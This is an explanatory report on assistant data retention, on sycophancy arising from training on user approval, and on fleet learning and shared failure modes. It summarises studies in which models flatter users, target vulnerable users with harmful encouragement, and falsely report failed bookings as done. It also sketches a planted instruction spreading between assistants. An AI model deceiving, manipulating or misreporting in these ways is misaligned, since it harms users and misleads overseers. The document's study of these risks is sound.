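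According to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, the company by default keeps requests to its home assistant for 18 months and uses them to improve its services, which includes training generative models. Users can choose 3 or 36 months instead, delete individual requests or turn the history off.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) covers Gemini on phones and in cars, which has a separate setting called "Keep activity". While this setting is on, Google trains on people's chats, including transcripts of spoken ones, but uses audio recordings only if the user agrees. Human reviewers read some of the chats. Google detaches these from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. If the user turns the setting off, Google stops training on future chats but still keeps them for 72 hours, and Gemini loses access to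 some connected apps, such as Google Workspace.

Sending feedback can reduce a user's privacy. If someone has turned "Keep activity" off but sends Google a comment on an answer, Google also collects up to 24 hours of that person's chats and can use them to improve its models. Amazon keeps a copy of the transcript when a user clicks thumbs-down, even if the user later deletes the conversation.

Apple stores Siri audio only if the user consents, under the terms in its *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, and only Apple employees may listen to it. By default, Apple keeps transcripts for up to two years. It may fine-tune models on them and may keep a small reviewed sample for longer. The transcripts carry a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't linked to the user's account. Users who don't want Apple to have their transcripts can turn off Siri and Dictation.

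These transcript rules date from February, before Apple (2026) announced a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, in June. Siri AI handles harder requests on servers called Private Cloud Compute, which Apple says keep nothing after returning an answer. Apple also says it gathers general trends in how people use its AI features only from those who have agreed to share analytics. It is unclear how the February rules apply to Siri AI.

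Amazon trains its models on people's exchanges with Alexa and employs reviewers to check what it calls an extremely small sample of them. Users can delete recordings and transcripts themselves, have Amazon delete them after 3 or 18 months, or choose to save no recordings. If they save none, Amazon deletes the audio after processing each request, and Alexa can no longer tell voices apart. Amazon still keeps the transcript for 30 days after the conversation's last exchange, partly to improve its services. A separate setting controls whether Amazon may use voice recordings to improve its services, but Amazon's description of that setting doesn't mention transcripts.

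Until 2025, owners of some of the more expensive Echo models could keep their recordings off Amazon's servers by turning on a setting called "Do not send voice recordings", which made the speaker process speech itself. Amazon withdrew the setting on 28 March 2025, as it prepared to launch Alexa+. Startup Daily's *Amazon’s going to send your Alexa conversations to its cloud* warned that Amazon would now hold recordings long enough to train on them. Gizmodo pointed out that two years earlier Amazon had paid the US Federal Trade Commission $25 million over allegations about its handling of children's voice data.

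Only about 0.03% of Echo users had turned on the setting that stopped their recordings from being sent to Amazon, according to The Independent. Most of the others may have owned a speaker without the option or never have heard of it, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean that few people minded sending recordings.

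## Why user approval can teach the wrong behaviour

Companies that train assistants on user feedback rely on approval as a fair sign that the assistant did well. It often is, but a user can approve of an action today, regret it next month, and be wrong both times about what was good for them.

Suppose an elderly man with a weak chest asks his assistant to warm up the living room on a January evening. It sets the thermostat to 24°C and he thanks it. When the gas bill arrives, he wishes it had persuaded him to accept 15°C and a blanket. His doctor would say that 15°C is bad for his lungs and recommend 18°C or a little above. His approval that evening is evidence of what he wanted at the time, but not of what he would later endorse or what would be best for his health.

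This doesn't mean the assistant should impose 18°C on an adult in his own home. The best it can do is probably to mention the bill and his chest, then follow his instructions. He might find the reminder tiresome and rate it lower than silent obedience.

### How training rewards what pleases at the moment

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate an assistant's replies, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the assistant's weights so that replies with high predicted ratings become more likely. Consequences that appear only after people have judged a reply, such as the gas bill, therefore don't affect the training.

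One result can be sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user where correction or doubt was called for. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases it. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Take a user who has stated a false belief. Before training, the model agrees in a share p of its replies. To keep the sum simple, let every agreeing reply score Δ more than every correcting one. After training, the share that agree is

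p′ = p·e^(βΔ) / (p·e^(βΔ) + 1 − p)

If p is 30% and βΔ is 1, the share rises to 54%. If the ratings favour correction equally strongly, so that βΔ is −1, the share falls to 14%. If the model never agreed with the false belief to begin with, the share stays at zero.

Whether a model becomes more or less sycophantic therefore depends on the ratings. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia took factual questions in which a user pushes a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several replies made a model more sycophantic, and on the rest it made the model less so.

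Agreement feels good, so people have reason to rate it highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with an AI model. Those given a version that readily took their side rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality and were keener to use the model again.

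*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tried rewarding its chatbot directly for user approval. The researchers trained a reward model to predict when a user would mark a reply with a heart, then compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts from real users. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so this was an increase from 1,000 to roughly 1,280 hearts per million messages. The same version scored 16% lower on helpfulness, as measured by a separate reward model. A version with less weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts and scored 4% lower on helpfulness.

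Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye more often. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished. Two other findings are more worrying. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be lonely or upset.

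### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

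Before release, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions. It also did well in A/B tests, in which a small share of users got the new model and OpenAI compared their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy and had no release test for it. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and A/B tests and released the update.

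A/B tests were a weak safeguard against this fault. They relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they rewarded the update for winning users' approval, just as its training had.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, take testers' impressions more seriously, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term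 satisfaction.

It is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the shift. OpenAI wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified it, but reported no test that removed this signal while keeping the other changes.

### Learning whom to manipulate

The year before, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in simulation that the effects could be much worse. The researchers had a small model with ordinary safety training talk to users played by another language model, trained it on the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the cycle. The conversations included therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice about risky decisions, and politics.

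Harmful behaviour reliably appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy chats, the model learned to encourage drug use when the user wanted to hear that it was fine. In the booking task, the model's tool returned an error that users couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model told them about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.

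Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for recommending drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy task again with only 2% of the users set up to approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from information about their character, and gave harmful encouragement only to them and sensible advice to everyone else. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, it scored about the same as before the training.

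Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples barely helped in the therapy task, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot.

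The experiment shows that rewarding approval can produce this kind of targeting, but not how often real products do it. That is because the researchers decided what their simulated users would reward, and they call one of the four set-ups unrealistic. The models are also small and now old.

Simple arithmetic shows why a company might miss the problem. If manipulation raises the approval rate by 25 percentage points among 2% of users and changes nothing for the others, the average rises by

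0.02 × 25 = 0.5 percentage points

Approval might go from 80% to 80.5%. In a trial with 10,000 ratings for each version, chance alone would often produce a difference that big. With a million ratings for each, the rise would be unmistakable but would look like a modest improvement. The company would have to break the figure down by type of user to see where the rise came from. Among ten million users, those 2% are 200,000 people.

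Evidence from real conversations is milder. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and found signs of severe vulnerability, such as a personal crisis, in about one in 300. Among conversations that users had rated, those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users had acted on Claude's words in ways that didn't reflect their own values, probably because many already regretted it.

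These figures are limited because people who leave ratings may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. But the figures are consistent with a difference between what users later endorse and what benefits them. Asking users again after a week would catch many regrets but miss any false beliefs they still hold.

### Do users teach flattery?

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), found only weak support for the explanation these cases suggest, that people like flattery, reward it, and so teach it to their assistants. The researchers counted agreement as a fault only where the user's claim called for correction or doubt, since agreeing with a correct claim is not flattery.

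The researchers examined three collections of human judgements about AI replies. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers hired by Anthropic, Chatbot Arena from members of the public who compare chatbots on a website, and Community Alignment from people in five countries. For each collection, they calculated how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

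| Collection | All claims | Correct factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the most common result was a tie. The preference for agreement was weak overall and often strongest where agreement was warranted, as with correct factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback doesn't broadly teach models to flatter. The +23.4 for Chatbot Arena is a serious exception because, of the three groups, its voters are the most like ordinary product users, and the claims in that column are the kind people make after a family quarrel.

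The Meta team found a larger effect without any training. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement, each with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before it. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the user profile's effect shrank to 3.87 points.

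Other research traces the habit to earlier stages of training. Models first learn from large amounts of text, then from example answers, and then go through preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested saved versions of three open models on three measures of sycophancy. After learning from example answers, the models already had scores at least 92% as high as they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 saved versions from 30 families and also found that most models gave way to users before preference training. But preference training largely determined which questions a model gave way on, so two models built from the same base could have quite different weak spots.

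This fits the formula above, in which training on ratings can only amplify agreement the model already shows. An assistant has usually learned to flatter from its training texts and example answers, so users don't need to teach it. Their approval can strengthen the habit, weaken it or shift it to particular topics, and a stored profile can trigger it without any approval. OpenAI's thumbs signal may still have done real harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined preference data but didn't train a model on it, and preference training in open models differs from rewarding whatever a product's own users liked.

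### Which remedies look promising

One remedy is to ask people for ratings later, after they have seen the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. A customer scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and up to 1 for buying something suitable, depending on the price. When the assistant trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the customers' scores fell below zero. For instance, it learned to claim that televisions had a resolution they lacked. When the simulated raters first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, both satisfaction and scores rose. A study with real participants also favoured the delayed ratings.

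Counting how often people come back would be a poor long-term measure, however, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were keener to return to the model that flattered them. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* for following individual users over time, because some harms build up through many replies that each look acceptable, and an average can hide a group that is getting worse. This is sensible but slow, and it requires a company to keep more data about people's lives.

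Developers can also balance the training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking which kinds of claim earn a reward for agreement in the data, and reweighting the examples where correction was needed. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing such agreement while changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. However, this method depends on detecting the false belief, which software can do for a sum but hardly for one person's account of an argument with their sister.

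Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't avoid the problem. In another of the Meta team's experiments, a judge marked replies according to instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness or social harmony. The resulting models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions emphasised the opposite values. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, so the gap is weak evidence about ordinary AI judges.

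Efforts to reduce sycophancy can also overcorrect. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models that resist users' suggestions also tend to resist good evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. The suggested answer was correct in half of these tests, so resisting it sometimes meant rejecting a correct answer. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy made the models less likely to adopt suggestions from either source.

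Limiting profiles looks like the most practical remedy for now, because a maker can do it without retraining anything. A child's nut allergy matters when an assistant suggests a recipe, but the parent's politics and self-image are irrelevant to whether some old wiring is safe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend leaving profiles out, or summarising them differently, when a task calls for factual correction. This should undo much of the increase in sycophancy they measured, but it doesn't address the sycophancy a model shows without a profile, which ranged from almost none to 48% in their tests.

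### From typed chat to devices that speak and act

Most of this evidence comes from typed chat. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) reports that, in tests, models that take in audio tended to be more sycophantic when the speech was faster, though with a fair number of exceptions. This gives some reason to expect sycophancy in smart speakers and cars, but the percentages may differ from those for typed chat.

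The profile effect probably carries over to kitchen speakers. Requests to them are short, so the assistant may well read its notes about the user right before the request, with no long conversation in between. The Meta team measured the largest effect in that arrangement.

A home assistant could learn to lie in the same way as the booking assistant. Suppose someone in bed asks it to lock the back door, and the lock jams. If the assistant says "done", the user thanks it. If it reports the jam, the user groans and has to go downstairs. Training on these reactions would favour saying "done". This is easier to prevent in a device than in a chatbot, because many locks can report whether the bolt has moved, and the maker can reward that instead of the user's reaction. Such checks help less with the elderly man's heating, because a thermometer can confirm that the room reached 24°C but not whether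 24°C was a sensible setting.

Chat studies also assume that the person who approves is the person affected, which may not be true in a shared room. If a teenager thanks the assistant for turning up the music, that doesn't show whether the music disturbed the baby asleep next door. A system that learns from thanks would favour whoever talks to it most.

Devices that take actions depend on sensors as well as on people. Of the sources that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested, a lookup tool was among the most persuasive, even when its answer was wrong. A home assistant might likewise accept a faulty window sensor's reading over the word of the person standing at the window. If its maker trains it to defer less to users, it may also become slower to accept a smoke alarm's warning.

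## How a fleet learns from many users

Fleet learning is any arrangement in which experience on some devices changes how others in the fleet behave. Suppose a smart lock sleeps to save its battery and ignores the first command it receives, and an assistant in one home discovers that asking for the lock's status first wakes it up. Without fleet learning, the assistant in every other home with that lock has to discover this for itself. Axios' *What Tesla knows about you* (2019) used the term for Tesla, which could share information from any one of its 500,000 cars with the rest.

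Designs for fleet learning differ mainly in what the device sends. A phone can send changes to the numbers in a shared model, an assistant can send a written procedure, and a car can send a video clip for its maker to train on.

### Averaging what phones have learned

Federated learning trains a shared model from updates computed on many devices, while the raw data stay on the devices. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to work published in 2016. Google has since used it on Android phones to predict the next word and suggest emoji, and Apple has used it for its keyboard and for Siri's personalised speech recognition.

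1. A server sends the current model to a group of phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi.
2. Each phone trains its copy on what its owner has typed.
3. Each phone sends back its new weights, but not the text.
4. The server averages the weights, and the result becomes the new shared model.

The average gives more influence to phones with more examples. If phone k trained on n_k examples and ended with weights w_k, and n is the total number of examples, the new shared weights are

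w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

Take a single weight that affects how readily a keyboard offers "tea" after "cup of". It starts at 0.50. Ana's phone trains on 10 sentences and raises it to 0.90. Ben's trains on 30 and raises it to 0.70, and Chloe's trains on 60 and lowers it to 0.40. The new value is

0.1 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.54

A plain average of the three phones would be 0.67. The weighted average counts every sentence equally, so Chloe, who types the most, has the most influence. A real system does this averaging for every weight in the model, over thousands of rounds.

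The text stays on the phones, but an update can still give something away. A large change in the weights connected with a rare surname, for instance, suggests that the owner has been typing it. Secure aggregation addresses this by letting the server learn only the total. In the example, the server needs the sum of 10 × 0.90 = 9 from Ana, 30 × 0.70 = 21 from Ben and 60 × 0.40 = 24 from Chloe. Each pair of phones first agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If Ana and Ben share 50, Ben and Chloe share 30, and Ana and Chloe share 70, the phones send:

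- Ana: 9 + 50 + 70 = 129
- Ben: 21 − 50 + 30 = 1
- Chloe: 24 − 30 − 70 = −76

The secret numbers cancel, so the three messages add up to 54, and dividing by 100 sentences gives 0.54 again. Real systems use far larger random numbers and can recover if a phone loses its connection halfway through. They also combine messages from thousands of phones, because in a group of three, Ben and Chloe could share what they know and work out Ana's figure.

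Secure aggregation doesn't stop the finished model from revealing something about Ana. Differential privacy limits that. The training program caps how much any one phone can change the result and adds random noise, so that the model comes out almost the same whether or not a particular phone took part. Engineers express the remaining risk as a privacy budget. Google uses a measure called zCDP, which for noise that follows a bell curve is

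ρ = Δ² / (2σ²)

Here Δ is the most that one phone can change the result and σ is the spread of the noise. A smaller ρ means more privacy. Engineers can lower ρ by adding noise, which tends to make the model worse, or by letting each phone contribute less often.

### Google's keyboard and protected hardware

Training a model on phones that people are using is difficult. When Google used its original method to train a Japanese model for Gboard, its Android keyboard, 35.5 million phones were available at some point over 38 days, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The server was also more likely to pick phones that were often charging, so their owners' typing probably had more influence on the model.

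In September 2026 Daly and colleagues described a replacement that moves the training off the phones. Each phone encrypts its training examples and uploads them to a server, where only a trusted execution environment can decrypt them. This is a sealed area of the server's memory and processor that the operator can't look into. The environment can run only programs that Google has already published in a public log, so outsiders can check what will happen to the data. For a Japanese model, this system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

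People's text now leaves their phones in encrypted form, which does not quite fit the usual meaning of federated learning. Google has redefined the term to mean that users control their data and which programs may process it, wherever the processing happens. Users therefore have to trust the protected hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the current generation has known weaknesses.

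The new system trained Gboard's English model in three weeks, compared with two months for the previous model. The privacy budget improved to 0.215, from 0.641 for the older model when the team recalculated it for the same training method. In a live test with 3.5 million phones for each version, people typed about as fast with the new model as with the old one and changed the keyboard's suggestions about as often.

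The formula gives a limit on how often an attacker could correctly guess whether a particular phone took part in the training, even if the attacker knew everything else about the training. For an attacker who thinks both possibilities equally likely beforehand, the limit is about 71% under the old budget and about 63% under the new, smaller one. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

Much of the improvement comes from better scheduling. The server has all the uploads before training starts, so it can spread them out evenly. In one comparison over 5,000 rounds, the new system used each phone at most three times and the old one up to eight times. The old system would have needed almost twice as much noise to meet the same privacy budget.

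Google already uses the new system for Gboard, but the largest model it has trained this way has 10 million weights. The smallest model in the Sleep-Time Training experiments was 400 times as large. Federated learning is therefore well established for keyboards, but the Gboard results don't show that it would work for the language model behind a home assistant.

### Sharing skills instead of weights

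An assistant could share the lock trick from the start of this section without any change to a model, by writing it down as a skill, a reusable procedure that other assistants load when they need it. People already install skills by hand from shared online collections. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automated the writing and sharing of skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent that works through tasks on a user's computer. The system runs in a daily loop.

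1. During the day, the system records each session, including the request, the agent's actions, any error messages and the final answer, and uploads it to a shared store.
2. It groups the sessions by the skill the agent used, so that successes and failures with the same skill sit side by side.
3. A language model compares them and decides whether to rewrite the skill, create a new one or leave things alone.
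4. At night, idle computers run the old and new versions on tasks from that day. A model judges which did better, and the system rejects any new version that doesn't win.
5. Every user's agent receives the accepted skills for the next day.

Ma and colleagues at Alibaba argue that one user's sessions rarely show whether a fix is generally useful or only suits that user's computer. Comparing sessions from many people who use the same skill in different circumstances is much more informative.

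They tested the loop for six days with eight simulated users and reported scores for four kinds of task. The last two columns show how many nights the system accepted or rejected new skill text. On the other nights it proposed none.

| Kind of task | Score on day 1 (%) | Score on day 6 (%) | Nights accepted | Nights rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0 | 60.3 | 1 | 2 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7 | 34.6 | 1 | 4 |
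| Creative work | 11.6 | 21.8 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety and alignment | 24.0 | 32.0 | 3 | 2 |

Some of these gains are probably luck. The safety score stayed at 24% after all three accepted updates. It rose to 32% only after the system retested the same skills one night and happened to get a better result. The last 4.5 points of the search score also came from a retest. Because the system carries forward the best result so far, a retest can raise the reported score but can't lower it. Ma and colleagues also didn't run a comparison in which the skills stayed fixed for six days.

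The gains in social and creative tasks are more convincing because they followed particular changes. In one case, the model rewrote a vague description of how to summarise workplace messages as a strict sequence of steps. In a smaller test with three requests, the score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, because the agent had lacked only details such as where to save the file and in what format. The score for working out deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%. This suggests that such changes help more when the agent lacks only details, and the lock trick is closer to that case.

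### Keeping the sessions private

SkillClaw uploads whole sessions, which in a kitchen would include everything a family asked for and whatever the assistant looked up. *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having each user's agent write its own lessons. Each agent keeps the sessions local and uploads only edits to its skills, with a short summary and a score for the task.

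In the team's privacy test, the uploaded edits contained about 5% of the sensitive details in a session, compared with 52% for an ordinary summary of the same session. The test tasks contained no real personal data, so the team also planted fake identity numbers and similar secrets in some sessions, and none of them appeared in the uploaded edits.

A model on the server then prepares a separate set of skills for each user. With three users, this raised average success on office tasks by 3.0 to 8.4 percentage points compared with agents that learned alone, depending on the models and software they used. The 44.4% gain that Yang and colleagues advertise is the best result for one model on one kind of task. Some results got worse. One model's success at auditing distribution centres fell from 75% to 50%, perhaps because advice that suited another model didn't suit it.

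In *FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026), all participants share a single skill, and each proposes a few small edits. A model removes private details, and a second check looks for anything on a list of that participant's private values. The server merges the edits and sends the candidate skill to all participants, who test it on their own examples and return only their scores. If the combined score is lower than before, the server keeps the old version.

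With ten participants, the shared skill outscored skills learned alone in all nine combinations of model and task, by 4.3 points on average. It usually scored within about a point of a version trained on all the participants' data in one place. The method also seems to work for larger groups, since training stabilized after five rounds with ten participants and nine rounds with a hundred.

Whether everyone should receive the same skill probably depends on how alike the devices are. When Yang and colleagues gave three different models one common skill for each kind of task, success was 9.8 to 12.2 points lower than with personalised skills. In Lan and colleagues' tests, all participants used the same model and worked on similar tasks. Identical speakers that control identical locks resemble Lan's tests, while a mix of phones, cars and televisions is closer to Yang's.

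### Sharing procedures but not preferences

Some of what an assistant learns shouldn't spread to other assistants. Knowing that a restaurant's website asks for the date before the number of guests helps anyone who books there, but knowing that a family avoids peanuts and likes to eat at six helps only an assistant serving that family. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ShareMem, a memory system built around this distinction. Assistants share notes on how to do a task and which preferences to check, but each one looks up the preferences themselves in its own user's memory.

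The team tested it on recorded web pages, with tasks divided among 20 simulated users. An assistant got a step right if it chose both the correct part of the page and the correct action. Across four models, assistants that shared experience had success rates 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points higher than those that had only their own user's past experience.

Sharing mainly helped users who were new to a website. The 4.10-point gain came when the assistant's own user had no history with the site. The gain fell to 1.30 points when the user's history covered the sites in about half the tasks, and it vanished when the history covered the sites in nearly all of them.

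A second test used 56 simulated users who wanted help with deliveries, shops and travel. With one model, average success was 7.0% with no memory and 26.9% with the user's own preferences. ShareMem raised it to 29.1%. When the team also let assistants see other users' preferences, success fell to 25.9%. The assistants sometimes applied another person's preferences, despite explicit instructions and labels showing that they belonged to other users. A user's own preferences contributed far more than anything learned from other people, and the same may well be true for a home assistant that handles food or heating.

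### Learning from cars on the road

Makers of driving software have published fairly detailed accounts of how they learn from a fleet, although their software isn't an assistant that people talk to. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), both from the robotaxi company Waymo, describe a cycle that the company uses to improve its driving model.

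1. *Selection.* A model called the Critic goes through driving records and flags poor driving. Reports from riders and local communities point to other problems.
2. *Preparation.* Waymo extracts the relevant data, and software labels what was in the scene. The system also generates examples of how the car could have driven better.
3. *Training.* Waymo retrains its models on these examples. Its largest models can't run in a car, so smaller ones learn to imitate them.
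4. *Testing.* The new version drives in a simulator where other traffic reacts to it, and the Critic checks whether it has fixed the problem.
5. *Release.* The fleet gets the new version once Waymo's safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

A car that encounters a new kind of roadworks on Monday won't handle it better on Tuesday unless Waymo has released an update. The Critic, the simulator and the driving software are all built from the same underlying model, so they may share some weaknesses. Waymo says people also review the evidence before a release, and a separate system in each car checks its planned path against traffic law and the limits of physics.

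According to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, if the owner has agreed to data sharing, a car can send Tesla clips of up to 30 seconds from its external cameras to train the software to recognise things like lane lines and traffic lights. Tesla says it doesn't link these clips to the owner or the car. After a crash or when an airbag opens, the car automatically records a clip that Tesla does link to the vehicle's identification number. The owner's consent doesn't cover a pedestrian in the picture, who is a bystander like a guest in the kitchen.

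A carmaker can't collect everything its cars see. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* says a clip can take up several megabytes and that cars send clips only in limited circumstances. In a post translated in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, says the fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day and that Tesla filters this for varied, interesting and high-quality examples. He doesn't explain how the filter identifies interesting examples.

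### Products and prototypes

Companies already use federated learning and central training on a large scale. The skill and memory systems are research prototypes, which their developers tested on benchmark tasks or simulated users.

| Design | What devices send | What the fleet receives | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Changes to weights | A new version of a small model | Widely used, for example in keyboards |
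| Training in protected hardware | Encrypted examples | A new version of a small model | Used for Gboard |
| Central training | Transcripts, recordings or driving clips | A new release | Widely used for assistants and cars |
| Shared skills and memories | Session records, edits or notes | Written procedures | Research |

### The case for shared learning

One device rarely encounters an unusual problem often enough to learn from it. If a road hazard turns up once in every million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 83 years. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, cars using its supervised self-driving software covered nearly 2 billion miles in 2025, so together they would have met such a hazard about 2,000 times. Similarly, if a certain model of boiler causes an assistant to make mistakes in one home in 100,000 each year, a single family will almost certainly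 never see the fault, but a fleet of a million homes would produce about ten cases a year, enough to give engineers a reasonable chance of finding the cause.

A fleet can also spread a fix before most users run into the problem. Human drivers mostly learn about black ice one at a time, and some crash. Waymo (2023) compares its updates to giving one car a driving lesson that teaches the whole fleet. That year, very heavy fog in San Francisco caused trouble for its cars. Waymo later tested a newer release in the same situation, and the software handled the fog smoothly. Waymo doesn't say whether the incident led to the improvement, but once the release was ready, every car could benefit, including those that had never driven in thick fog.

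By December 2025, Waymo reported less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers would have had. Some of the reduction comes from its sensors and maps rather than from shared learning. But if each car had to learn from its own mistakes, the cars would need to make far more of them, endangering passengers and people who never chose to ride in one.

Fixes also reach people who never report a fault. Someone who blames themselves when the lock doesn't respond, or who has given up on the assistant, gets the same repair as the neighbour who complained. The same update channel could spread a fault just as quickly, but if lessons stay local, people are left to struggle with problems that have already been solved on someone else's assistant.

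Sharing probably helps people with little history the most. ShareMem's results suggest this, since sharing helped most on websites the user's own history didn't cover. People who have just bought their first smart speaker, have moved into a home full of unfamiliar devices, or delete their recordings every week are in a similar position. If the assistant can draw on procedures learned elsewhere, it can work the boiler properly on the first day without collecting months of data about the person who lives there.

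## How one fault can reach the whole fleet

Devices in a fleet can go wrong together for different reasons. In a common-cause failure, they fail because they depend on the same component or service. If a maker's speech-recognition servers stop, a million speakers stop responding to speech, although the speakers themselves still work. In contamination, wrong or harmful material enters something that many assistants share, such as training data, a skill store or a memory store. One family might teach its assistant to unlock the back door without asking, and that behaviour might end up in a skill that every other assistant loads. In contagion, unwanted behaviour passes from one assistant to another through messages, files or memory. A car assistant might send the home assistant a message containing a planted instruction, which the home assistant follows and forwards.

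The repairs differ too. An outage ends when engineers restore the service. After contamination, they must also find the bad material and undo whatever the fleet has learned from it. Contagion can start again after a clean-up if even one affected assistant keeps sending messages. Outages and contamination both pass through something central that the maker controls, which at least gives the maker a place to stop them.

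### The argument and its premises

The argument that shared learning turns local faults into fleet-wide ones has four premises:

1. Many devices share a component, such as a model, a cloud service or a skill store.
2. That component changes with what users do.
3. Some of what users do is mistaken or malicious.
4. The checks before release miss some of the resulting faults.

A fault that starts in one home can therefore reach the whole fleet.

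The premises show only that this can happen. It could still be rare, so the measured rates matter more than the logic. Contamination by users requires all four premises, but a common-cause failure can occur even if the fleet learns nothing from users. The devices only need to share a component that fails.

### Depending on the same service

Devices in a fleet may depend less on shared parts than they appear to. A phone and a car can use different versions of the same model, a smart lock can also have a physical key, and cloud companies run backup copies of their services in several places. If devices mostly failed independently, a fleet would be no more fragile than the same number of separate devices.

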